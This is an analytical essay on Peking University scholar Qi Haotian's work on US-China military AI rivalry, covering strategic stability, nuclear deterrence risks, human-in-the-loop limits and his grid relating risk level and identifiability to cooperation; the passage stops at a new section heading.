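# Qi Haotian on US-China Military Competition in Artificial Intelligence

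## How China and the United States see each other's military AI

China and the United States are both building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and each plans with the other in mind. Qi Haotian (祁昊天), a tenured associate professor at Peking University's School of International Studies, has published on this rivalry since 2021. He studies technological change and national security, the link between military strategy and technology, conflict management, and social science methodology. He also teaches game theory and strategic studies and is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Peace Studies, according to his Peking University staff page.

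Qi sets out his account in four texts. The earliest is the Chinese chapter on AI in Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2021), *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a volume that came out of workshops held by the US Institute of Peace (USIP) in late 2020. Lora Saalman wrote the American counterpart. Qi followed it with a longer article in the 2021 volume of the journal *China International Strategy Review*. Qi (2025), *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), is a work of theory that sorts AI relations between countries by how dangerous an application is and how easily the danger can be recognised. The latest text is an essay, Qi (2026), *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, where "coopetition" means competition and cooperation between the same parties at the same time. A Chinese version appears in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection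 from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, whether it orders spare parts, sorts intelligence, steers a drone or advises a commander. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, calls building AI into its forces "intelligentization" (智能化) and treats it as the third stage of its modernization. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the stages in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. The first, mechanization, gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. The second, informatization, draws data from those weapons and connects them. By the third stage, there is so much data that the PLA needs AI to manage it and to speed up decisions.

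Qi's underlying concern is strategic stability, in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. Strategic stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. AI could threaten this capability by making nuclear forces easier to find.

### The two programmes

In his 2021 article, Qi described two militaries that wanted much the same things from AI. Both hoped algorithms would collect, merge and transmit data, freeing people for analysis. The Pentagon was pursuing Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a design for linking forces across all the services, in which AI would help commanders see which units were available and suited to a task. Its Project Maven, launched in 2017, used algorithms to read drone footage faster. China wanted command systems with more autonomy, predictive planning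 tools, and better ways to combine intelligence from different sources. Both wanted drones that work smoothly with other systems, fight with less supervision in uncertain conditions, and withstand cyber and electronic attack.

The Pentagon's unclassified AI budget rose from $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, when it supported more than 600 projects. Qi gave no matching figure for the PLA, so his comparison of the two militaries' efforts is based on their aims, not their spending. He thought China lagged behind the United States in basic algorithm research, software frameworks and high-end chip manufacturing. He thought China had an advantage in data because it faced fewer obstacles to collecting and using it, which made algorithms easier to train.

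That last judgement needs a qualification, because Chinese defence specialists have worried about a shortage of military data. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports this concern in their writing from 2020 to 2022. China has not fought a war in over four decades, its exercises lack the intensity of combat, and experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Loose rules on gathering data may help a company train a face-recognition system, but they do little for a weapon that has to recognise a warship under fire. The specialists seem to have understood this problem better than Qi did.

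Qi wrote in 2026 that AI was already widely integrated into both countries' weapons, support platforms and systems, and that Washington was pressing for faster deployment. Wang and colleagues found that PLA-affiliated publications from January 2024 to July 2025 concentrated on logistics and on kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it. The publications still named scarce data as a weakness.

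In 2021, Qi called it an open question whether this amounts to an arms race, and one that depends on how the term is defined. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, which Kot takes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, two countries are in an arms race only when their military spending grows at abnormal rates, and known spending on military AI falls far short of that. In the broad sense, each country fears falling behind and hurries because the other does. Kot accepts the broad description, the one that fits Qi's later argument.

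### Technological determinism and human agency

Qi sees the same division of opinion in both countries. Technological determinists expect new technology to transform war and hope it will favour their own side. When a system proves risky, they look for a more advanced one, and so treat safety as a question of effectiveness. Others start from human agency and ask who may decide to fire, and how people can stay in charge of machines that act faster than they do.

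In practice, the dispute is often about whether a system must wait for a person to approve its action (a human in the loop) or may act unless a person intervenes (a human on the loop). Advocates of the second arrangement point to threats such as hypersonic missiles, which leave very little time for approval. Qi replies that even a purely defensive system can raise a false alarm and pass it up the chain of command.

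Qi wrote in 2021 that the human-centred view still prevailed over technological determinism within the PLA, and he traced this to traditional Chinese military thought and Marxist philosophy. He documents the split between the two views mainly for China, though it may well exist in the United States too. The writers he cites for each camp are Chinese, many of them contributors to the newspaper PLA Daily. For the United States, he offers the ethical principles of a Pentagon advisory board and a general picture of enthusiasm for AI, fed by anxiety about rival powers.

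Qi calls for a balance, though he leans toward human agency. In the long run, he wants machines to understand human values, because he thinks machines that only follow written rules will not be reliable enough. This is an awkward position for him, since he objects to the determinists for offering technical solutions to technical risks.

Bresnick's findings suggest that Qi's two camps overlap a good deal, since the same person can share the worries of the second and back the programme of the first. From 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI, Bresnick picked out 59 that discussed obstacles to developing it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers distrusted the technology because they could not explain its outputs, doubted that people could always control it, and feared that errors would start or widen a war.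 Most thought the United States was ahead. Yet they generally favoured building the systems, which they saw as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

It is risky to assume that the sceptics speak for the Chinese military. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed difficulties, which biases the sample towards worry, and does not claim that their authors influence the PLA. Wang and colleagues studied a later and more strictly military set of more than 100 articles and found little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. The two samples differ too much to prove that opinion has hardened.

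### "Win the race but lose security"

In 2026 Qi shifted his focus from opinion within each country to how the two governments affect each other. He argues that neither side trusts the other, that each sees the other's new deployments as pressure, and that each wants advantage as well as safety. He concludes that both could "win the race but lose security".

Mistrust is the easiest premise to support. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, writes that Beijing sees American export controls, investment screening and blacklists of Chinese firms as an effort to contain China and deny it technological progress it has a right to. Some Chinese scholars see the Pentagon's AI programme similarly. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI and strategic stability, treat it as a bid to preserve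 US military superiority and hegemony. Bresnick notes that the national security establishment in Washington, meanwhile, worries that China will overtake the United States.

Qi adds that the two countries lack effective channels of communication. That was still true of official contact when he wrote, as the governments had held one round of AI talks, in May 2024. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, but it had not begun by early September, when Xiao (2026) set out what it should cover in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. Unofficial contact is much more extensive. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II dialogue (talks between experts and former officials, outside government) since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues.

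Qi is less specific about the second premise. He writes that a new deployment by one side prompts the other to commit equal or greater resources, but he names no deployment and no response to it. Ding and Jiang offer something close to an example, though only as advice. They describe the American build-up as a danger to stability, then urge China to raise its own intelligentized combat capability while also promoting global rules. Qi's own earlier work suggests another explanation. In 2021 he observed that battlefield data was outgrowing what people could process. Any large military with that problem would buy AI, whatever its rival did. Some of what looks like reaction is probably ordinary modernization, and Qi's essay gives no way to tell the two apart.

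The third premise is that both governments want more than safety. Much evidence supports this in China's case. Wang and colleagues describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American capabilities by mid-century, and Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, describing intelligentization as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The premise fits the United States less well. Qi himself says that Washington wants AI in order to preserve its advantages, and his 2025 article also describes the United States as trying to maintain its military lead. A country defending its lead is defending the status quo, at least in the balance of power, even if it uses new and threatening means. Qi's claim that both sides seek favourable change therefore obscures the difference between a country trying to stay ahead and one trying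 to catch up.

Qi therefore expects a race that neither side will leave. American commanders have signalled restraint and Beijing has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but he gives these statements little weight because neither government is willing to look weak. Other Chinese scholars are more hopeful. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") that linked supply chains, common dangers and cross-border communities of engineers restrain the rivalry, and calls the result "symbiotic competition". Qi accepts that common dangers give both sides a reason to cooperate, but doubts that recognising them is enough to stop a cycle driven by suspicion.

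### Is it a security dilemma?

All this resembles a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened and respond, leaving both less secure. Qi rejects the label, more firmly in Chinese than in English. In English he writes that the predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma and that its effects could be worse, because "neither side is motivated merely by a desire to preserve the status quo". In Chinese he writes that it is not a security dilemma (并非"安全困境") and is potentially worse than one. He also gives the reason without "merely", writing that neither side starts from contentment with the status quo (满足现状).

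The difference affects whether reassurance could help. In the English wording, fear is still part of the problem, with ambition added to it, and a government that arms partly out of fear has less reason to arm once the fear subsides. In the Chinese wording, the two governments want incompatible things, so better information about each other's aims might only confirm their worst suspicions. Qi does not explain why the wordings differ.

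The theory gives the Chinese version some support. Kot uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 definition of a security dilemma, in which one state's effort to make itself secure *inadvertently* endangers another, so intended harm does not count. On a strict reading, the states in a security dilemma must be willing to accept the existing order if they can be sure of one another. Two governments trying to change that order in their own favour are rivals and do not fit the definition.

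But Qi's argument is weak because it infers motive from behaviour. Kot also sets out the view of offensive realists, who hold that no authority stands above states to protect them and that power is therefore the surest route to survival. On this view, even a government that wants only to survive will try to get ahead. It may therefore seek advantage out of fear or ambition, and an observer in Beijing or Washington cannot easily tell which. The security dilemma arises from that uncertainty. To show that the concept does not apply, Qi would need evidence that each government would keep pushing for advantage even if it felt safe, and he offers none. The claim in the English wording is weaker and easier to defend.

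Xiao calls the AI rivalry a security dilemma, a label Qi resists. Following the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed the concept in 1950, Xiao lists four elements: an international system with no authority over states, mutual suspicion, competitive measures taken for self-protection, and less security for everyone as a result. Xiao finds many of these features in the AI rivalry. No binding treaty governs the technology, suspicion is deep, and American restrictions and exclusive alliances have not made the world feel safer. Qi could agree with nearly all of that, but he disputes that the competitive measures are taken for self-protection. Xiao gives little support for this element, describing a general turn towards protectionism and security competition around the world but saying little about what Beijing and Washington want from AI. Xiao is also writing about AI as a whole,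 where commercial and scientific aims mix with military ones, while Qi's claim is about armed forces.

In the classic security dilemma, a state cannot tell whether another state's weapons are for attack or defence. Kot argues that a similar dilemma arises when a state cannot tell whether another's technology is for civilian or military use, and assumes the worst. How hard this is to judge depends on how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are joined. Kot finds that American export controls on China since the 1990s tightened as both factors made the use of Chinese technology harder to judge. The United States once approved sales to civilian users and refused those that would significantly strengthen the PLA. It came to regard that distinction as unworkable, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to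 the whole country.

This explanation gives fear a larger role than Qi does, and Qi's own description of China supports it. In 2021 he presented military-civil fusion, the pooling of civilian and military resources, as the way China develops its military AI. The same policy gives American officials a reason to treat any Chinese AI company as a possible supplier to the PLA. But Kot's explanation rests on a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and that case concerns trade in technology. Armed drones and battlefield command networks clearly have a military purpose, so for the deployments that worry Qi most, the older uncertainty about whether they are meant for attack or defence still matters more.

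## How military AI could weaken deterrence

Qi argues in his 2021 article that both the strengths and the weaknesses of military AI can upset deterrence. He lists six dangers from its strengths. AI can make restraint less rewarding, expose nuclear forces, blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations, aggravate cyber conflict, speed up decisions and recommend unethical attacks. He lists three more from its weaknesses. AI systems cope badly with situations outside their training and with false data planted by an enemy, reach conclusions in ways people cannot see, and have no moral understanding.

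An AI system can be good at one task and bad at another, so a theory in which success and failure are both dangerous is not necessarily impossible to refute. For example, software that reliably spots a missile launcher in a satellite image may be useless for judging whether the launcher's crew is bluffing. Qi also accepts that AI can help stability, since leaders can use it in war games to vary the weapons, allies and other conditions and see where a decision might lead.

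### Deterrence as a repeated game

Qi uses game theory to explain the first danger. Two rivals who will meet only once have good reason to cheat, since neither will face punishment later. If they expect to keep meeting, each can respond in kind to the other's restraint or cheating. Game theorists call the influence of those later rounds the shadow of the future. Qi applies this idea to nuclear weapons. If a first strike cannot disarm a country, that country can strike back, so the game has another round and both sides benefit from restraint. He argues that AI makes weapons more precise and efficient, which reduces the likely number of rounds and makes the later ones worth less.

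A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not Qi's, shows the logic. Suppose each side earns R = 3 points in a round when both hold back and P = 1 when both attack. A side that attacks while the other holds back earns T = 5. Both hold back until one attacks, and after that neither holds back again. Let *w* be the weight each side puts on the next round compared with this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance of a next round.

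- Holding back for good is worth R/(1 − *w*).
- Attacking now is worth T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).
- Cooperation therefore holds if *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.6, holding back is worth 7.5 points and attacking 6.5. At 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and attacking about 5.7, so cooperation ends.

Better targeting probably changes the payoffs rather than directly lowering this weight, because a more accurate missile does not make a government less patient. If AI helps an attacker destroy more of the other side's weapons, the attacker gains more and suffers less from retaliation. Increasing T from 5 to 7, or P from 1 to 2, raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. Cooperation then fails at a weight of 0.6, even though neither side cares less about the future. The weight itself falls only indirectly, when a government fears a disarming strike and doubts that it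 will survive to the later rounds.

Nuclear deterrence also depends less on repeated interaction than Qi suggests. If retaliation is certain and ruinous, striking first is worse than holding back even in a single encounter, so patience does not matter. The repeated game is a better model for the disputed territories Qi mentions, where the same patrols meet repeatedly. For nuclear weapons, his argument depends almost entirely on whether AI can threaten a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

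### Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

Qi thinks military AI can weaken deterrence, and his second danger follows from this. AI can quickly sort data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors, run networks of these sensors with little supervision, and recognise targets. A technologically superior country could then track a weaker rival's nuclear forces and pass their positions to weapons able to destroy them. The weaker country could no longer be sure that enough of its force would survive to retaliate. In his 2026 essay, Qi writes that the stronger country is tempted to disarm the weaker one, which faces a "use it or lose it" dilemma because it could lose its weapons if it waits.

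In his chapter in Kim and colleagues, Qi writes that perceived capabilities are enough to destabilise the nuclear balance, even if the technology does not work. A government cannot test whether a rival's algorithms would find its submarines, and it could lose its deterrent if it guesses wrong, so it has reason to prepare for the worst. In the American counterpart to that chapter, Saalman makes a similar point about the B-21, a bomber that may be able to fly without a crew. Saalman thinks such possibilities strongly affect China and Russia even if the United States never puts them into practice.

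Qi's colleague Wang Dong disagrees about the nuclear danger. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) give three reasons for thinking that AI has very little effect on nuclear deterrence.

- **Detection.** AI can only process the signals that sensors pick up. If a sensor cannot register a target, better software does not help, and the defender can also plant false signals.
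- **Destruction.** Drones with conventional warheads cannot break open a hardened silo. They are also unlikely to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, and a limited fleet of underwater drones cannot find and sink every missile submarine in the ocean.
- **Interception.** Shooting down a missile just after launch means getting drones close to the launch site, which is as hard as attacking the launcher. Later in its flight the missile is too fast for drones. AI may help existing defences pick out the real warhead, but it makes interceptors neither much cheaper nor much more reliable.

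Their argument about detection is persuasive, but it matters less when sensors record a signal that nobody has time to notice. Their argument about destruction has a larger gap. They imagine drones that both find and destroy the target, but an attacker could find it with AI and destroy it with a nuclear missile. They also ask whether an attacker could find *every* launcher, which is a very demanding test. They quote figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that put China's stockpile at 290 warheads in 2019 and the American one at 6,185. China has expanded its arsenal since then, but a country with a small force could lose confidence in its deterrent well before it risked losing its last missile.

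Saalman's chapter describes ways around the problem of distance. An underwater drone could wait at a chokepoint that submarines must pass on their way to patrol, rather than search a whole ocean. Machine learning could use the past movements of road-mobile missiles to predict where they will go next. But Saalman reports that naval experts tend to be sceptical of the threat to submarines, and wants people who understand the physics of water to join the US-China talks. AI could also help China conceal its weapons and deploy decoys. Some possible countermeasures carry their own risks. For example, a nuclear-armed drone may be harder to destroy than a manned bomber but also harder to control once it loses contact.

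Ding and Jiang agree with Qi. They cite an American method in which stealth drones drop sensors, and software maps the patrol patterns of mobile missiles. They also cite a University of Missouri team that trained an algorithm to pick out suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. The second example is weak evidence of a threat to China's deterrent, because an air-defence site is much easier to find than a launcher that moves and hides.

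The weaknesses Qi lists also weaken the case for his second danger. An algorithm that fails in unfamiliar conditions, or that an enemy can fool, is a poor basis for a disarming strike. An American president would have to trust it to find nearly every target on the first attempt, against crews trained to deceive it. This makes a deliberate strike less likely, but Chinese planners would still have reason to fear one because they cannot count on the algorithm failing. Qi could therefore be right about what governments may believe, even if Jia and Wang's assessment of AI's abilities is correct.

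Much then depends on how confident China is in its second strike. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that described the problem as manageable, for example by building silos better able to survive a first strike. It also predicted that better reconnaissance would give distrustful governments more credible information. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects nuclear powers that trust their second strike to be less likely to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. States that doubt theirs may behave differently. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could push a state towards launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any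 land. Saalman's 2021 chapter more cautiously forecasts that AI might speed up such a change in China without being decisive.

### Conventional war, cyber attack and speed

Jia and Wang also argue that AI makes conventional war between great powers less likely. In their view, China and the United States can each destroy the command centres, air bases, aircraft carriers and radars on which the other's forces depend, so a war would quickly cripple both. Cheap drone swarms would make these attacks more effective, but drones have too little range and power to replace what was destroyed. Each side would have more reason to avoid a war because it would have more to lose.

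This overlooks the advantage of striking first. Jia and Wang themselves say that a force that loses these sites can no longer fight as a whole, and that drones able to survive and retaliate on their own are a long-term prospect. Until such drones exist, the side that attacks first may face much weaker retaliation. Qi's reasoning about the second strike also applies here, which suggests that AI could make a conventional crisis less stable.

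Qi's third danger is that a conventional war could turn nuclear. He suggests that AI could let conventional weapons disable nuclear ones, even in hardened silos, which would give the country under attack a reason to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. He gives no calculation to show that conventional weapons could disable missiles in silos. But an attacker could threaten nuclear forces without meaning to, as Jia and Wang acknowledge. They quote the Chinese arms control experts Zhao Tong and Li Bin on underwater drones, which threaten both attack submarines and nuclear missile submarines. If the United States sent drones after China's attack submarines, China might conclude that the targets were its missile submarines. According to Saalman's chapter, China adds to the confusion by mixing conventional and nuclear systems, partly to deter attacks on either.

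The fourth danger arises in cyberspace, where preparing to defend a network can look like preparing to attack one. Qi points to US Cyber Command's doctrine of "defending forward", which he thinks blurs the difference. A country whose warning systems stop working may expect a missile attack and escalate before it is too late. Saalman adds that Chinese specialists are particularly interested in "left-of-launch" operations, which stop a missile before it is launched, and that AI could help an attacker forge orders or corrupt surveillance data.

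The fifth danger Qi describes is speed. Faster surveillance and planning may help win battles, but they leave less time for diplomacy to prevent fighting. AI could make a crisis escalate faster into war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one.

The sixth danger, ethical misjudgment, has less to do with deterrence. Qi cites American special forces missions in Afghanistan that failed after shepherds spotted the troops. A system designed only for efficiency might recommend killing such witnesses. This danger overlaps with the last of his three weaknesses, that a machine can learn from past operations which actions succeeded but not which of them were morally wrong. Both are serious objections to autonomous weapons, but Qi does not explain how they would bring two nuclear powers closer to war.

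### When AI fails

The first weakness Qi lists is poor generalisation. A system can fit its training data so closely that it performs badly on anything else, and a wartime enemy has strong reasons to do something new. Qi doubts that AI could tell a bluff from the start of a real attack. If it underestimates the danger, the response may be too weak to deter, and if it overestimates the danger, it may cause the escalation that deterrence is meant to prevent.

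An enemy can also cause these errors on purpose. Qi cites researchers who fooled Google's image recognition by altering pixels, and face-recognition systems that failed when people wore specially designed glasses. The military equivalent might be a decoy that software classifies as a missile launcher. Qi adds that a third party could use such tricks to make two major powers misread each other, although neither intended harm.

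Both problems are harder to catch because neural networks are opaque. An officer who receives an unexpected warning cannot check the reasoning behind it. Ignoring the warning gives up the speed for which the military bought the system, while accepting it leaves the decision to the machine. Qi also describes a confusion familiar from other automated equipment, in which operators believe a system is in one mode when it is in another. This may do no harm while the system works, but when it fails, nobody may be following closely enough to notice.

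Qi makes the general point that distrust of opaque systems can hinder crisis bargaining between the two countries as well as command within each. Deterrence relies on signals, so each side must be able to interpret the other's moves and explain its own. Suppose that software recommends dispersing China's missile launchers, and Chinese commanders follow the recommendation without knowing the reason for it. If Washington asks what the movement means, Beijing may be unable to give a convincing answer even if it wants to.

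### The limits of a human in the loop

Qi thinks that keeping a human in the loop solves only part of the problem. The person may make the final decision, but the machine has already selected the information, ranked the threats and suggested a response. In 2021 he wrote that the machine would determine what the person "sees, thinks, believes, and decides". That goes too far, since officers can question a report or ask for another source. But they need time to do so, and AI tends to leave them less of it. Ding and Jiang cite work at Carnegie Mellon University that cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

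Ding and Jiang also explain why people trust machines too readily. People resent betrayal by another person more than failure by a machine, tend to accept a system's output without checking it, and assume that the safety checks on an old system carry over to a new one. Their military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to pick out suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little except approve its choices. Saltini and Pan (2024) point out in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that distrust can be harmful too, because an operator who has stopped believing the system may ignore a correct warning.

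Saltini and Pan suggest analysing a nuclear command system as engineers analyse a power station, by tracing how one fault leads to another. They start with an AI system that falsely reports an attack. Backup systems might correct the error, and if they do not, an operator might catch it by checking the original data. An invented example shows why the original data matter. If the backups miss one false alarm in 100 and the operator independently misses one in 100, both miss one in 10,000. But if the operator sees only the data that misled the backups, and so makes the same mistakes, the rate stays at one in 100 and having a human in the loop does not make the system safer.

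Qi's 2026 essay extends the argument from a single decision to the whole military system. He distinguishes three levels.

| Level | What AI does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Processes intelligence, guides drones and shortens the time from detection to attack | Local errors, usually limited in scope, that could still spread |
| Theatre | Combines intelligence from several services and helps commanders assign forces and fire | Fighting that outruns commanders or draws them into escalation |
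| Strategic | Helps find nuclear forces and informs national leaders | A weaker second strike, or a decision based on false or biased information |

At the strategic level, Qi worries most that AI is "embedded" at many points in the chain between sensors and leaders. The Chinese version uses the word 嵌套, which suggests nesting. A rule about who may launch a nuclear weapon, such as the one Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on in 2024, covers only the end of that chain. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* draws the same distinction between human control over the use of nuclear weapons and the presence of AI in the systems that command them.

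Saalman's 2026 survey provides some evidence for this idea, linking AI to Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and satellites, and to the maintenance, testing and planning of American nuclear forces. None of these systems controls the decision to launch a weapon, but a false radar reading or a mistaken report that a bomber is unfit to fly can change what leaders think is happening and which options they think they have. The evidence is uneven because Saalman often has to rely on technical journals, media and industry reports, and it does not show how much weight commanders give to any one system.

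The three levels are also less separate than Qi's scheme implies. A drone that tracks a submarine is a tactical system, yet it could threaten a country's second-strike capability. The danger therefore depends less on the level at which a military uses AI than on what the system tracks and whether the other side thinks its nuclear forces are at risk.

### What has changed since 2021

Qi based much of his 2021 argument on the limits of "narrow" AI, systems built for particular tasks. He wrote that all existing AI was narrow, that it lacked common sense, and that the current family of algorithms might be running out of potential. He also thought progress would be fundamentally limited without breakthroughs such as efficient chips and advanced quantum computers. These premises are out of date. Neural networks have continued to improve without quantum computers, and general-purpose models now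 do many kinds of work without separate training for each. The American military is using such models. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to supply frontier AI for classified Pentagon networks, partly to support decisions in war.

His point about reliability holds up better, because it does not depend on AI being narrow. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* accepts that capabilities have improved greatly, but says that protecting systems against manipulated inputs has proved very hard. It also notes that there are no data for learning how to fight a nuclear war. A more capable model may reason better about an unfamiliar crisis than the systems Qi had in mind, but nobody can check its judgement against a record of similar cases.

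Better AI could make over-trust worse, because people who closely watch a system that often fails may stop checking one that is nearly always right. Horowitz expects that experience with AI will make people less likely to defer to it automatically. That is plausible for logistics or intelligence analysis, where users see their mistakes and can learn from them. Nuclear crises are too rare for people to learn this way, and one mistake could be catastrophic.

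## Which AI relations allow cooperation, and where technology restrictions fit

China and the United States compete over military AI, yet in November 2024 their presidents agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Qi's 2025 article tries to explain how the two governments can do both. Qi thinks other scholars too often place AI relations on a single line from competition to cooperation, which doesn't explain why the mix changes from one use of AI to another, or why allies quarrel. He mentions US friction with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea over chips and the lithography machines used to make them.

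Qi proposes starting instead from the risks of each application. He applies this approach to states, the European Union and large technology companies, and accepts that politics and geography also shape their relations.

### Level of risk and risk identifiability

The level of risk is how much harm an application could do. Qi leaves out probability because it overlaps with his other variable. He places military systems, power grids, medical diagnosis and sensitive personal data at the higher level. The lower level includes shopping recommendations, stock control and games, where regulators or engineers can usually contain the harm.

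Risk identifiability is the likelihood of recognising a particular risk. It is high for coding errors, data leaks and hardware faults, since tests and audits can usually find them early. It is low when harm builds up slowly, depends on the surroundings or comes from several systems interacting. Qi's examples of low identifiability include complex military applications and decision-support software.

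Qi treats the two variables as independent. When both sides can recognise a danger, they can build trust or at least expect the same threat, so they lean towards cooperation. When they cannot, suspicion grows. The level of risk then affects how far they cooperate or draw apart. This gives four types of relation:

| | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to recognise** | Regulation and control (监管防控): cooperation limited to preventing harm | Joint development (协同发展): active cooperation for mutual gain |
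| **Harder to recognise** | Race and confrontation (竞赛对抗): a tendency towards conflict | Cautious isolation (谨慎隔离): a tendency to decouple |

Under regulation and control, two hostile governments may share information without trusting each other, because each fears an accident. In cautious isolation, the parties face no urgent danger that would make them cooperate, and they avoid closer contact because the risks are unclear. They may also restrict transfers of data and technology to avoid depending on each other.

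### The five cases

Qi places nuclear risk control in the category of regulation and control. His evidence is the presidents' statement, along with expert discussions of a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow and of ways to report AI incidents. This is his most useful case because the same two rivals are racing elsewhere, so their general hostility cannot explain why they cooperate here and not there. But the cooperation he describes consists of one statement and some proposals. The statement may also have required little of either government, if neither had wanted a machine to launch its missiles.

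The classification also fits poorly with his own definitions, because nuclear command relies on decision support and on many connected systems, both of which he lists as sources of risk that are hard to recognise. The theory works better if it separates the obvious danger of letting software launch a missile from the danger of a slight bias in an early-warning system, which is much harder to spot. It would then predict agreement about launch and continued rivalry over sensors and warning, which is roughly the present situation.

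Military modernisation falls under race and confrontation. Qi's examples are AI-assisted cyber operations and lethal autonomous weapons, which could malfunction and start or widen a conflict. He cites American projects as evidence of a race, including Replicator, which combines AI, networks and unmanned platforms. He names no Chinese project here, so he documents only one side of the race. He also cites US Navy and Army guidance from 2023 and 2024, which warned that generative AI can present invented information as fact. The two services had evidently recognised that risk, but it is harder to detect when a model is inventing information.

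Qi puts competition over large language models in the same category. He cites American arguments that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world, and statements by officials and executives who divide AI along ideological lines. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek's capable, low-cost model strengthened American support for technology controls in early 2025.

Most of this evidence concerns the fear that China will get ahead, rather than the fear that a model will fail unexpectedly. Qi distinguishes risk from threat, which depends more on a rival's capabilities and intentions, and here he mainly describes a threat. A Chinese model whose weaknesses were thoroughly tested and well understood might worry Washington more, because the PLA could rely on it. Low identifiability is therefore a poor explanation for this race.

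His example of joint development is green industry, particularly farming, where AI can monitor crops, time irrigation and predict pests. He cites a South Korean programme in Kenya, a digital factory project between China and Germany, and Chinese and European transport associations that renewed their cooperation agreement in 2024. These examples show China working with partners that are not its allies, but none pairs it with the United States, so they leave open whether a low, recognisable risk is enough to bring the two rivals together.

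Qi's example of cautious isolation is the energy use of computing. The International Energy Agency warned in 2024 that AI could greatly increase electricity demand, but Qi finds that countries mostly deal with the problem alone because it does not directly threaten national security. This is the least convincing of his five classifications, because he lists power grids among the high-risk applications and electricity is easy to measure. In his defence, the total effect is hard to foresee. More efficient models use less power for each task, but people may then use AI so much more that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Still, a simpler explanation for the lack of cooperation is that each country runs its own grid and sees little to gain from a joint scheme.

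### Does the grid predict anything?

Qi chose his cases because they were typical of their categories, so they can illustrate the theory but not test it. He wants variables that researchers can measure and compare, but he gives no scale for either one and no threshold between high and low. For now, the grid is more useful for classifying relations than for predicting them, because someone who already knows that two countries are racing can conclude that the risk must have been hard to recognise.

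Qi expects relations to change as risks become easier or harder to recognise, which could be tested. If better testing reveals how autonomous weapons fail, countries that were racing to build them should become more willing to regulate them. He offers no example of such a change in military AI. He also doesn't explain how countries that recognise a danger, and are considering an agreement to limit it, would check that the other side keeps its word. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would find it much harder to confirm that a drone no longer has software for choosing its own targets, since its owner could reinstall the software in minutes.

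### When countries judge a risk differently

Qi regards identifiability as more objective than his other variable, the level of risk, which depends partly on the values, institutions and power of whoever is judging it. Two parties may recognise the same danger but disagree about how serious it is. The one that sees less danger will want to cooperate, while the other will want precautions.

His example is data security, which China and the European Union take more seriously than the United States does. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from Europe to the United States. The two sides agreed on a replacement only after the United States had strengthened its protections. The United States, as the less worried party, had to accept more of the EU's terms.

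Qi expects that if the danger is also hard to recognise, the parties will take unequal security measures, which makes friction more likely. He contrasts the United States, which emphasises keeping lethal autonomous weapons under control, with Russia, which sees them as a possible "game changer" and has resisted limits in UN talks.

This part of the theory explains disagreements that the four-way grid would miss, but it treats each government as if it held one opinion. The European Commission approved Privacy Shield and the court later struck it down, so European institutions disagreed about whether American protections were good enough.

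### A commercial language model in an army

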